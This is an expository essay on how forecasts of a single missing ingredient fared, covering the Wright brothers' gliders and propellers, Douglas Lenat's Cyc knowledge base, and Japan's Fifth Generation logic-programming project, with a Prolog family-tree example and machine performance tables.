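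The Wrights also wanted a better way of balancing. Lilienthal had kept his gliders level by swinging his body, which limited their size. The force of a gust grows with the area of the wings and the speed of the wind, but the pilot's weight stays the same and he can shift it only so far. The Wrights instead twisted, or *warped*, the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and lifted more. The correcting force then also came from the wind, so it grew with the disturbance. A movable surface in front of the wings controlled climbing and diving.

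In 1900 the Wright brothers' glider needed much stronger winds than they had expected, and they got about two minutes of free gliding instead of the hours of practice they had planned. In 1901 they made longer glides and discovered that warping the wings could turn the machine the wrong way. The wing at the steeper angle met more resistance and slowed down. It lost more lift from the drop in speed than it gained from the angle, so it sank when the pilot expected it to rise. A fixed vertical fin at the back made this worse. The brothers solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping, and in the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some in winds of 36 miles an hour.

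### Wilbur Wright's own forecast

In 1901, Wilbur told the engineers that once someone had worked out balance and steering, the age of flying machines would have arrived, because "all other difficulties are of minor importance". His own forecast should be tested in the same way as the one about engines.

It ran into trouble in the same lecture. Wright reported that the 1900 glider had been "sadly deficient in lifting power", and that the larger one of 1901 gave scarcely a third of the lift they had calculated. The calculation was simple. Experimenters estimated the lift in pounds as

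lift = 0.005 × *V*² × *S* × *c*

where *V* is the speed of the air in miles per hour, *S* is the area of the wings in square feet, and *c* is a number that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. For a curved wing at 3 degrees, Lilienthal's tables gave a *c* of 0.545. With 308 square feet of wing in a 17-mile wind the formula predicts 243 pounds, almost exactly the 240 pounds that the glider and its pilot weighed. In practice such a wind would not hold up even the empty glider, at 100 pounds.

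Wilbur suspected that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that the standard figure of 0.005 was at least 20% too large, and that Lilienthal's value for *c* was nearly 50% too large. Correcting all three brings the predicted lift down to about 100 pounds. The brothers also thought that placing one wing above the other reduced the lift further, which would account for the rest of the shortfall. No single mistake explained the failure, so the glider would still have lifted less than predicted if only one figure had been corrected.

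An engine could have compensated for the poor wings only if it were much more powerful. At a fixed angle of attack, lift rises with the square of speed and the power needed rises with the cube, so tripling the lift by speed alone takes about 1.7 times the speed and five times the power. Better wings reduced the power the Wrights needed, which helps to explain how they flew with 12 horsepower.

To get better wings, the Wrights had to stop trusting the published data. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the forces on small model wings. They tabulated the results for nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in 2.5-degree steps, and used them to design the 1902 glider. They later said that this laboratory work "alone made an early solution of the flying problem possible", which is hard to reconcile with Wilbur's statement that everything except control was minor.

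Propellers were a second surprise. In 1901 Wilbur had said that men already knew how to build engines and "screws" good enough for flight. Maxim had found earlier that no two experts agreed about how a propeller works in air, and that the available formulas contradicted one another. When the Wrights turned to marine engineers, they found only rules of thumb. They argued about the theory for months, sometimes until they had persuaded each other and swapped sides. They eventually treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let them use their wind-tunnel tables.

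The Wrights' first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's. With propellers as inefficient as their rivals', the Wrights would have needed about 16 horsepower to get the thrust they got from 12. Their engine could produce 16 horsepower for only a few seconds.

The brothers also had yet to solve balance and steering fully when they made their first powered flights. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet against the wind. On the first, Orville found the front rudder so sensitive that the machine kept rising and darting towards the ground, and one dart ended the flight after 12 seconds. The next year they found that the machine would sometimes roll over sideways in a turn, whatever the pilot did. On one flight in 1905 it tipped up on one wing while circling a thorn tree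 and tore off several branches. They did not fully overcome the problem until the end of September 1905, after which their flights quickly grew longer.

Wilbur's forecast was partly right. Balance and steering were missing, at a time when the best-funded projects were spending their money on power, and people did have to learn control by practising in the air. His claim that success would follow was too strong, because the wings and propellers he took for granted would have kept the machine on the ground. The wind-tunnel work and the propeller theory each took the brothers only months, whereas control took them from 1900 to 1905. He was therefore nearly right to call the wing and propeller problems "minor", if he meant quick to solve. But he could not have known this in 1901, because he had not yet recognised how much work they would need.

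### Which claim about the engine failed

The rival view, that the light engine made flight possible, has some merit. In still air a glider can only descend, and by the figures in Wilbur's lecture, gravity supplied the 1901 glider with between 2 and 3 horsepower. A machine could not have stayed in level flight without an engine, however well the pilot balanced it. Hobbs credits the Wrights with correctly diagnosing control as the basic problem, but he also writes that without the internal combustion engine they would probably never have succeeded so completely in their lifetimes.

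The engine was even the last major part the Wrights added. By the end of 1902 they had good wings and a glider they could control, and in 1903 they built a larger machine on the same lines, added an engine and propellers, and flew. That machine needed the engine's power to fly. In 1904, when the engine ran badly and there was little wind, its successor slid off the end of the track without rising. An engineer who had named power as the missing piece in the 1880s could have cited all this as evidence that he was right.

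He would have been right that flight needs a light engine and that none existed in his day. By 1901, however, builders could make engines of roughly the weight and power that flight required, although buying a small one was still awkward. Maxim reported 8 pounds per horsepower in 1892, which suggests that engines for large machines were light enough even earlier. He also noted that large engines weigh less for their power than small ones, so his result doesn't show exactly when a one-man aeroplane became possible.

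The forecast was that a light engine would bring success with everything else as it then stood. This proved wrong, since Maxim and Langley both had the power they needed, Maxim years before the Wrights, and neither of them flew. Their failures don't show what a good engine would have done for an otherwise sound aeroplane, because Maxim's machine stayed on its rails and Langley's never got a clean launch.

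Most of the people who asked for a lighter motor did not insist on a particular kind. Those who believed it had to burn petrol were partly right. Maxim's steam plant, even with its boiler and water included, was as light for its power as the Wrights' engine. But Maxim expected oil engines to be better if someone could make them light enough, because they burned less fuel for the same power, needed no boiler and lost less water. These advantages made little difference to a 59-second flight but were important for flights of several hours.

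The belief that the engine came first also delayed work that didn't need one. Gravity can power a glider, so people could have started learning control while engines were still far too heavy. Wilbur Wright thought Lilienthal was the first to grasp that balance was the first great problem of flight, not the last. Before Lilienthal, Wright said, people usually spent many thousands of dollars fitting engines to machines that proved uncontrollable when finally tried.

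## Hand-built common-sense knowledge in Cyc

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project he worked on until his death in 2023. He thought that computers lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge that people share and rarely state, and that people would have to enter it by hand before machines could learn the rest by reading. Nobody could check this diagnosis for at least ten years, whereas the Wright brothers could test theirs within a season by seeing whether a glider flew. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus calls him the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, meaning AI that stores knowledge as explicit statements and reasons over them by rules.

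### From mathematics to common sense

Lenat turned to common sense after two of his programs stopped finding anything new. The first, AM, appeared in 1976. He gave it about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. AM altered the code that defined its concepts and kept the variants its heuristics rated interesting, and in this way it arrived at prime numbers. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

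Lenat first blamed the heuristics. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM kept opening up new areas of mathematics but couldn't discover new heuristics to suit them. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, but this proved much harder than Lenat had expected. In *EURISKO*, he traced the difficulty to his programming language, Lisp. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a mathematical concept written in it often gives another sensible concept, but a small change to a heuristic almost always gives a useless one.

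Lenat designed a language for heuristics and built a second program, EURISKO, around it. The language helped EURISKO find some new heuristics and work in eight fields, including chip design and the design of fleets for a war game. But like the first program, EURISKO eventually ran out of discoveries. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum write that they had expected computing time to be the limit, but concluded that the program needed a large share of "consensus reality", their term for what everybody knows.

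Everyday knowledge was therefore at least the third missing ingredient Lenat had named in about ten years. He had already supplied a way to find heuristics and a better language for them, and the program had got further before it stopped. The weakest-link model predicts this when several parts are poor, so there is reason to doubt that the next repair will be the last. There was also no direct evidence that either program had stopped for lack of everyday knowledge. Nobody had given EURISKO a large stock of it and watched the program keep going.

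Separate evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. They worked well within their own subjects. Dendral, which Feigenbaum helped to build, finds the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one compound, geometry alone allowed about 43 million structures, and four further layers of chemical knowledge cut these to one. But expert systems failed abruptly outside their subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a program for skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. By contrast, an engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, draw an analogy with leaking pipes, or try shaking the device.

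But Dendral's success shows the value of specialist knowledge, not of broad everyday knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the importance of specialist knowledge a principle and the importance of breadth only a hypothesis, because they had less hard evidence for it.

Their examples from language make the best case for breadth. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", readers take "it" to mean the dog. If "wanted" is replaced with "smashed", they take "it" to mean the window. Readers have to know what people tend to want and what they can smash, because grammar doesn't settle which meaning is right. Programmers could supply enough of this knowledge for any one text, but each new text required more.

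### The forecast

Lenat started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium American companies formed partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia. A small team would first encode about 400 articles, one of each distinct type. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the rest of the roughly 30,000 articles, mostly by copying the entry for something similar and editing it. At one paragraph per person per day, this came to about 150 person-years.

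The plan depended on new articles eventually requiring few new common-sense entries. In 1985 each new article required dozens. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles.

By 1987 the plan had three stages. People would first write a broad knowledge base by hand. Cyc would then acquire knowledge faster by reading, and finally, once it reached the frontier of human knowledge, by doing its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the first two stages to take about a decade each and to end in a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. They estimated that the first stage would require under a million *frames* (records that each describe one concept), 200 person-years of work and $50 million.

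They based the figure of a million on three estimates. An encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, and 30 frames for each makes 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project was planning for 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, estimated that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, which makes 800,000 over 200,000 hours. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 30 frames per article and the four memories per hour were guesses.

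Lenat (1989) gave the most exact date. Only half joking, he answered the title question of *When Will Machines Learn?* with "September 1, 1994". When he wrote, Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994. He predicted that at roughly that point it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself, partly from online texts.

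The forecast contains all three kinds of claim. The claim of lack was that machines had almost none of the knowledge everybody has. Lenat called the absence of a knowledge base like Cyc "the major bottleneck" to automatic learning, and thought it also held back language understanding and expert systems. The claim of payoff was that a machine with enough of this knowledge would learn faster and faster, because people and machines learn new things by relating them to what they already know. The claim of means was that people would have to write the knowledge down, piece by piece, in a formal language.

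There was a good argument for entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Writers leave out what their readers already know, so an encyclopedia never mentions that a person can't be in two places at once. A program needs this knowledge to understand the text but can't find it there. Lenat saw two ways around this. Researchers could build a robot with all of an infant's instincts and raise it for years, or they could write down tens of millions of facts and rules themselves.

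Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned a third possibility in a list of things that lovers of elegant theories wish were true: "If only our neural net were big enough." In the same passage they mocked the hope for a "Secret Ingredient" of intelligence. They said almost all the power was in the bulk of the knowledge, which made bulk knowledge the decisive ingredient. They hypothesized that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. The 1985 paper likewise assumed that AI researchers had for many years understood enough about representing knowledge and drawing inferences, but that nobody had sat down and done the work.

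Lenat and Feigenbaum ranked their claims by confidence. They thought the evidence for specialist knowledge was overwhelming and the evidence for breadth was strong. They had a "moderate basis" for the three stages, and only suggestive evidence that anyone could complete them before 2000. They also wrote that they were betting their professional lives on the main hypotheses.

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith criticised Lenat and Feigenbaum for jumping from broad intuitions about intelligence to detailed engineering plans with hardly any theory in between. They had not explained, for instance, what makes a database entry mean anything. Smith thought that the meaning of a representation depends on how and where someone uses it, and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents. He also doubted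 that so much of its knowledge had to be explicit. On his view, the team could complete every entry and still not have a machine that understood them.

### How Cyc works

The first encyclopedia article that Lenat's team encoded was about coke, the fuel. It described coke as a hard, grey, porous substance left over from heating coal without air and used to extract metal from ore. The team entered coke's colour, its hardness, its main ingredient and the process that consumes it as *slots* in a frame.

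The team then asked what the writer had assumed readers knew: that half a piece of coke is still coke, that a process usually consumes its fuel, and that metal must be worth more than the ore and coke that go into it, or nobody would make it. They moved each fact to the most general frame for which it was true, so they had to enter it only once. Most of what they first wrote about irrigation, for example, ended up under "transporting", where it later applied to rain as well.

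This early version stored everything in frames. Around 1990, the team re-entered the knowledge in CycL, a more expressive logical language, according to an archival essay by Yuxi Liu that is excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). Each entry is an *assertion*, such as "Socrates is a human", or a rule, such as "if something is human, it is mortal". Most assertions hold only by default, so Cyc can infer that a bird flies and withdraw the conclusion when someone adds that the bird is a penguin.

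People also hold beliefs that contradict each other, and facts change. In an ordinary logical system, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove anything, so Cyc places each assertion in a context, or *microtheory*. "Socrates is alive" is true in a context for 420 BC and false in one for today. The doctrines of Christianity and Islam can go in separate contexts, with what they share in a more general context above both.

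Contexts also made it harder to add knowledge. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 of them, and Liu quotes researchers who found that a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new fact.

*Inference engines* are the programs that draw conclusions from the assertions. The main difficulty, according to Lenat and Marcus (2023) in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, is that a general-purpose engine is far too slow when the logical language can express everything people say in English. Cyc therefore has many specialised engines, each fast at one kind of problem. Lenat reported two dozen of these in 1989, and Liu puts the eventual number at about a thousand. That growth is hard to reconcile with the early assumption that the field already understood inference well enough.

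### A doctor's question, step by step

In 1985, Lenat and colleagues used an example to show how general knowledge could make an expert system less brittle. A medical expert enters this rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has X. The rule looks sensible to human readers only because they know what doctors, patients and questions are. To an ordinary expert system, those words are arbitrary labels. It cannot predict when the rule might fail, so the expert has to add each exception after a wrong diagnosis reveals it.

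Cyc would find the exceptions as follows.

1. It asks the expert what "asking in an interview" is, and the expert points to an existing frame for querying.
2. Cyc looks for a list of ways in which asking in an interview can fail, and finds none.
3. It looks up how to work out such a list. The definition says to split the action into its steps and collect the ways in which each step can fail.
4. Querying is a kind of two-way communication, which consists of one person telling another something and then the reverse. It also involves remembering.
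5. The frames for these general actions have no lists of failures either, but they do list conditions for success. The listener must be able to understand, the speaker must want to communicate, and the memory must be accurate.
6. Cyc negates each condition and fills in the doctor and the patient.

The result is a list of exceptions that nobody had entered. The patient may have misunderstood the question, remembered wrongly or not wanted to tell the truth, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply. Another possibility is that the doctor didn't want to ask the question, which Cyc can mark as unlikely because another entry states that doctors provide a service to patients.

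The example shows why the method is attractive. Its general facts about communication would work equally well for a police interview or a job application, and a person can check every step. But somebody must already have entered each of those facts in a form that fits the others. The authors also chose the example and picked out the entries it needed. It therefore shows that the method can work on a suitable case, but not how often a large knowledge base would contain the right entries for an unexpected one.

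### Forty years of entries

The take-off had not happened by the end of 1994. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. He and Feigenbaum had budgeted two person-centuries for a million concepts. According to Liu, Lenat now expected Cyc to begin learning by itself within another ten years. In 2001 he predicted that it would have 100 million assertions by 2007, as many things as a typical person knows.

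Sixteen years after the 1987 diagnosis, others were still naming the same missing ingredient. Feigenbaum (2003) wrote that vision programs did well in specific situations but lacked breadth of knowledge, and that language programs lagged in attaching real-world meaning to words.

Lenat spun Cyc out into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that he had declared the system ready for wide commercial use that year, 31 years after the start. In the passage Tsai quotes, Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is ten times the labour and, ignoring inflation, four times the money estimated in 1987. Liu concludes that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

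Cycorp survived as a business, which is unusual for a small technology company of its age. But Liu found that all of its known commercial work used standard methods for expert systems, combining data and retrieving information, much like services that Oracle and IBM sell. He found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over them. Its developers also never entered it in the public benchmarks that other AI researchers use, so outsiders had little basis for comparison. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and says he never managed to use it.

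Because Cyc was closed, the lack of public evidence for general intelligence is a slightly weaker sign that it fell short than it would be for an open system. Some of the work was for the military and private clients, and good results could have stayed secret. But a machine that was teaching itself everything humans know would have been hard to hide, and Cycorp had strong commercial reasons to publicize it.

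One explanation for why Cyc didn't take off is that it still had too little knowledge, but estimates of how much would be enough kept growing. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 20 to 50% of a million concepts would do. In 1989 Lenat wanted tens of millions of entries, and by 2001 he was aiming for 100 million. Part of the increase comes from a change of units, since one concept can have many entries. Even so, a supporter could always reply that Cyc needed a little more knowledge. The 1985 paper had already allowed for this reply by saying that if Cyc failed to improve other programs, the team might simply have to wait until it was nearly full size.

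Alternatively, the knowledge may have been necessary but not decisive, because Cyc still lacked fast enough inference or a good way to turn English into logic. Or perhaps, as Smith suspected, explicit statements capture too little of what people know. Cyc's history doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Language models provide better evidence, because they acquired much of the same knowledge in a different way.

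### What text turned out to contain

A language model starts with no facts about dogs or windows and acquires them only by learning to predict text. Lenat was right that writers rarely state the obvious, but what they write depends on it. Across billions of sentences, people want dogs and smash windows far more often than they want windows and smash dogs, and a network that learns such patterns predicts text better. A large collection of articles therefore contains much of the common sense that the individual authors left unstated.

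In 2011 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for this, the Winograd Schema Challenge, with questions much like Lenat and Feigenbaum's sentence about Mary. He meant it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In a typical item, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program that always chooses the same noun can't get both versions right. The designers also tried to avoid items that a program could answer using simple word associations.

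In a 2016 contest with questions of this kind, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. On the standard set of 273 questions, Trinh and Le reached 64% in 2018 with an ensemble of language models, and OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% in early 2019. Later that year, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi and colleagues) reported 90% for a language model trained further on some 40,000 similar problems. People score about 95%. None of the three language-model systems used Cyc or any other hand-written store of rules, though people wrote the training problems for the last one.

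The 90% overstates how much common sense the models had. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that many items contained accidental clues, so they built a new test, using an algorithm to filter out such items. The same kind of model scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Marcus and several designers of the original challenge accepted that machines had beaten it, but thought that passing it required less common sense than the designers had supposed. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people now routinely rely on them for work that assumes everyday knowledge on almost any subject.

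Lenat's claim that early programs failed because they lacked broad everyday knowledge has held up well, and the systems that finally coped with ordinary language had acquired a great deal of it. His claim that people would first have to write this knowledge down as logic did not hold up as a general rule, because machines could get it from text.

Lenat's claim is easier to defend if it was only about the 1980s. He and Feigenbaum wrote that hand-crafting was the fastest way to get knowledge into a program "in the 80's", and nobody at the time had the computers or the digital text to train a modern language model. The 1985 paper said that AI programs could draw practically nothing from raw text, which was true when it was written. They wrongly assumed that this would stay true until people had finished the first stage by hand. They also played down highly parallel computers, arguing that most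 difficult tasks can't be split into many parts, but neural network training turned out to be a task that can be.

Even the principle that learning is slow for those who know little may be correct. Language models read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, as one would expect of a learner that starts with almost no knowledge. Engineers made this kind of learning practical more by supplying enough text and computing power than by making it efficient.

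Lenat's prediction about the benefits of common-sense knowledge is harder to judge. Once machines had broad knowledge, they did become much more flexible and could learn new material by reading, roughly as he had predicted. But he expected the knowledge to come first and make reading possible, whereas language models gained both, along with some ability to reason, from the same training. Nobody supplied everyday knowledge alone, so nobody knows whether it would have been decisive.

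### The case for explicit knowledge

Lenat did not accept that language models had made Cyc unnecessary. In a paper written in the last months of his life, he and Marcus argued that language models' answers are plausible but not necessarily correct. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising claim, it produced a citation to a nonexistent article, with a real journal and real authors. One study found that models' answers about whether a number was prime changed from one month to the next. Lenat and Marcus also received contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

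They thought language models made these errors because the models still understood too little about how the world works and handled knowledge and reasoning badly. So in 2023 Lenat was still claiming that machines lacked common-sense knowledge, even though these models had been trained on most of the internet.

Lenat and Marcus set out 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. It should trace its reasoning back to the original facts and give the source of each. It should also revise its conclusions when new information arrives and keep a sound estimate of the limits of its knowledge. Cyc can record every step of an argument, so a person can audit even a long one. Lenat and Marcus proposed a hybrid of a language model and a formal reasoner, in which each would make up for the other's weaknesses.

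*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) renews the argument. It maintains that language models have remained unstable and brittle as their use has spread, and agrees with Lenat and Marcus that such models should be paired with a reasoner. But it considers Cyc poorly suited to this role because it is complex and proprietary, and suggests that its secrecy may be why it had so little influence on AI research. It favours goal-directed common-sense reasoning instead, to meet Lenat and Marcus's 16 requirements and two more.

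Traceable reasoning matters, particularly in medicine or law, where someone may have to justify a decision later. A fluent answer with an invented source is worse than no answer. But a visible chain of reasoning only shows how a system reached its conclusion. The conclusion can still be false if one of the rules is wrong, or if the case is an exception to a rule that holds only by default. A person who checks the chain can find the bad rule and fix it.

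A hybrid would also have to translate ordinary language into logical statements before it could reason about them. If a language model does the translating, its translation errors will carry through to the reasoner's conclusions, even when the logic is sound. The reasoner could still catch some errors, such as a statement that contradicts one already in its knowledge base.

This defence also rests on a different benefit from the one Lenat originally promised. In the 1980s he said that hand-written knowledge would let machines begin to learn by themselves. By 2023 he was arguing that it would improve the reliability of machines that had already learned from text. The second claim could be right even though the first forecast failed, and it is much easier to test. Researchers could give the same questions to a language model with and without Cyc and count the errors, but Cyc is closed, so few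 people outside Cycorp can try this.

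## Logic programming in Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project began two years before Cyc. Its founders put inference first, rather than knowledge as Lenat did. They wanted a new kind of computer that could draw logical conclusions at great speed, and chose logic programming as the way to build it.

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the project, which ran from 1982 to 1993 at the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to transistors to ever denser chips. The fifth generation was meant to break with the basic design all these machines shared, usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor fetches data from a separate memory and works through a program step by step.

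Committees met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to settle the plan. Koichi Furukawa, who became ICOT's deputy director, describes it in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993). ICOT would develop a prototype with about 1,000 parallel processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. A logic programming language would connect the hardware to the software.

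Furukawa and Kazuhiro Fuchi, the head of ICOT, started from the conjecture that logic programming was the "bridge" between parallel computers and the processing of knowledge. This amounted to claiming that computers lacked fast inference, that with it they could process knowledge in ways existing machines could not, and that the way to supply it was to build parallel machines around a logic language. In a 1992 guide to its demonstrations, ICOT still described logical inference over knowledge bases as the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing.

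The evidence for choosing logic programming was thin. Furukawa had come across Prolog, the first popular logic language, in California in 1976. He later wrote a Prolog program that solved Rubik's Cube in about 20 seconds, which convinced him that Prolog was the right language for processing knowledge. *Metalogic machines*, Ringwood's sympathetic account of the project's reasoning, presents the arguments for Prolog as anecdotes, "since this is the nature of faith".

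Others doubted the choice from the start. Slides from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2014) recount an exchange at the October 1981 conference where the Japanese announced the project. Feigenbaum pointed out that Americans had worked on AI for 25 years and the Japanese for a few at most, in effect asking why ICOT wasn't using Lisp, the standard language of American AI. Fuchi replied that Japan was no longer a baby but a boy, who should listen to adults and also judge for himself, and that the adults might have too much experience to see clearly.

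### A family tree in Prolog

A logic program consists of facts and rules. This one describes a small family:

```
parent(hana, aki).
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yuki).

grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts: Hana is a parent of Aki and Ken, and Ken is a parent of Yuki. The last line is a rule. Capital letters stand for anybody, ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". So X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z.

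To find Hana's grandchildren, a user types the query `grandparent(hana, W)`. Prolog then searches for a W that makes it true.

1. It matches the query with the rule, which leaves two goals: find a child Y of Hana, and find a child W of that Y.
2. The first fact meets the first goal, with Aki as Y.
3. Prolog looks for a child of Aki and finds none.
4. It goes back, drops Aki and tries the next fact, which makes Ken Y. This is called *backtracking*.
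5. The third fact gives Ken a child, so the answer is Yuki.

Each successful match is roughly one logical inference, so this answer takes four. The programmer only defined what a grandparent is, and Prolog did the searching. The same rule also works backwards, so the query `grandparent(V, yuki)` finds Yuki's grandparent, Hana.

Logic programming suited several parts of AI very well. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) gives grammar as an example. The rule that a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase translates almost word for word into Prolog, and Prolog's built-in search can then analyse sentences without a separate parsing program.

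### Parallelism that looked free

The family tree doesn't require Prolog to try Aki before Ken. One processor could follow up Aki while another follows up Ken, or two processors could work on the two conditions of the rule at once. A conventional program lists its instructions in order, so someone has to work out which of them can safely run together. Early in the project, Kowalski praised ICOT in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* for recognising that logic programming had greater potential for parallel machines.

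That potential was harder to use than it looked because the two conditions in the grandparent rule share the person Y. If two processors work on the conditions separately, one may pick Aki as Hana's child while the other picks Ken as Yuki's parent, and they then have to reconcile their results. If processors follow up different children, each must keep its own record of who Y is. Furukawa wrote that Prolog's way of searching seemed too complicated for an efficient parallel version.

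ICOT also wanted a general-purpose machine. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, explains that ICOT's language had to express many kinds of parallel algorithm and a complete operating system. An operating system consists largely of processes that run side by side and wait for one another, and Prolog had no good way to describe them. Furukawa's example is a ticket machine, which takes money and then has to wait for the customer to press a button for a destination. Backtracking doesn't suit such a machine either, because the machine can't take back a ticket it has printed.

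In 1983 ICOT invited Keith Clark and Steve Gregory from London and Ehud Shapiro from Israel, who had designed two experimental languages for such processes. Ueda recalls in a talk, *言語をつくる* (Making Languages, 2018), that Shapiro looked at ICOT's list of requirements and said, "Too many good features." The group then asked for the smallest set of features that would be enough. Ueda answered in December 1984 with a language called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), and he wrote a working prototype in a day and a half.

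GHC adds a *guard* to each rule, a set of conditions written before a vertical bar. A process waits until it has enough information to check the guard. Once a guard succeeds, the process commits to that rule and abandons the alternatives. ICOT built its parallel language, KL1, on this idea.

Commitment makes processes much easier to control, but it gives up automatic search. If a program commits to Aki as Hana's child, it will conclude that Hana has no grandchildren, because it can't go back and try Ken. Furukawa called this a serious drawback. ICOT's researchers found ways to write the search into each program, but these had limits. One method requires the programmer to know in advance which items the user will supply and which the program must find, so it is impractical for a database where users want to supply any item and ask for any other.

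By the end, the project had two kinds of logic programming. In Ueda's diagram of the finished system, ordinary logic programming sits next to knowledge processing, and concurrent logic programming, which uses guards, sits next to the parallel hardware. Ordinary logic programming could search, while the concurrent kind could run efficiently on many processors. Few programs could connect the two, and Furukawa later conceded that most of ICOT's AI research never made it into the concurrent framework and so contributed very little to the final machines.

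### Why the leaders thought they were right in 1987

After four years of work, Fuchi and Furukawa judged the conjecture substantially confirmed. By then ICOT had built two models of a single-user logic computer and written its entire operating system in an extended Prolog. Its researchers had also designed GHC and written language-processing programs. This work was good evidence that people could write large and varied programs in logic languages, but much weaker evidence about parallel machines, since ICOT didn't finish its first 64-processor computer until March 1988.

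Fuchi's 1987 paper on translation shows how such evidence could mislead. It gives the time that two programs took to analyse the grammar of three English sentences:

| Sentence | Older program (BUP) | Newer program (SAX) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112.5 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| 2 | 23.5 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| 3 | 61.5 seconds | 1.01 seconds |

Fuchi concluded that analysis by logic programming was extremely fast and therefore practical. But the table compares two logic programs, one 30 to 64 times faster than the other, and includes no program in another language. The experiment also used an ordinary VAX computer, so it was no evidence for special hardware. It covered only grammar, and the hard part of translation is handling meaning.

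### What ICOT built

ICOT built its machines in two series. The Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI) had one processor and served mainly as a tool for the researchers. The Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) was the real goal, and the Multi-PSI, which linked 64 PSI processors, was a step towards it. Ueda gives these figures:

| Machine | Completed | Processors | Inferences per second | Copies |
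|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | 35,000 | 100 |
| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | 330,000 | 300 |
| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | 5 million | 6 |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million | not given |

The first machine slightly beat its target, which Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, puts at 30,000. The Multi-PSI shows the price of parallel work. Sixty-four PSI-II processors at full speed would make about 21 million inferences per second, but the Multi-PSI reached only 5 million. (The comparison is rough, because the single machines ran a different language.)

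ICOT designed five versions of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), the largest with 512 processors. Feigenbaum and colleagues put the speed at 150 million inferences per second and noted that this was within the planned range. It was near the bottom of that range, which ran up to a billion, but ICOT reached it with far fewer than 1,000 processors. Furukawa warned that practical programs might run much more slowly than the peak. According to a forecast in JIPDEC, a machine in a large cabinet might reach a billion inferences per second by 2000.

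The applications gave mixed results. The best was a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. It solved some problems about 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and it proved several previously unproved theorems in algebra. Another program worked out the wiring on computer chips. It ran 16 times as fast on 64 processors as on one, which made it about as fast as a single high-end general-purpose computer. ICOT also had programs for legal reasoning, natural language processing and aligning protein sequences for comparison.

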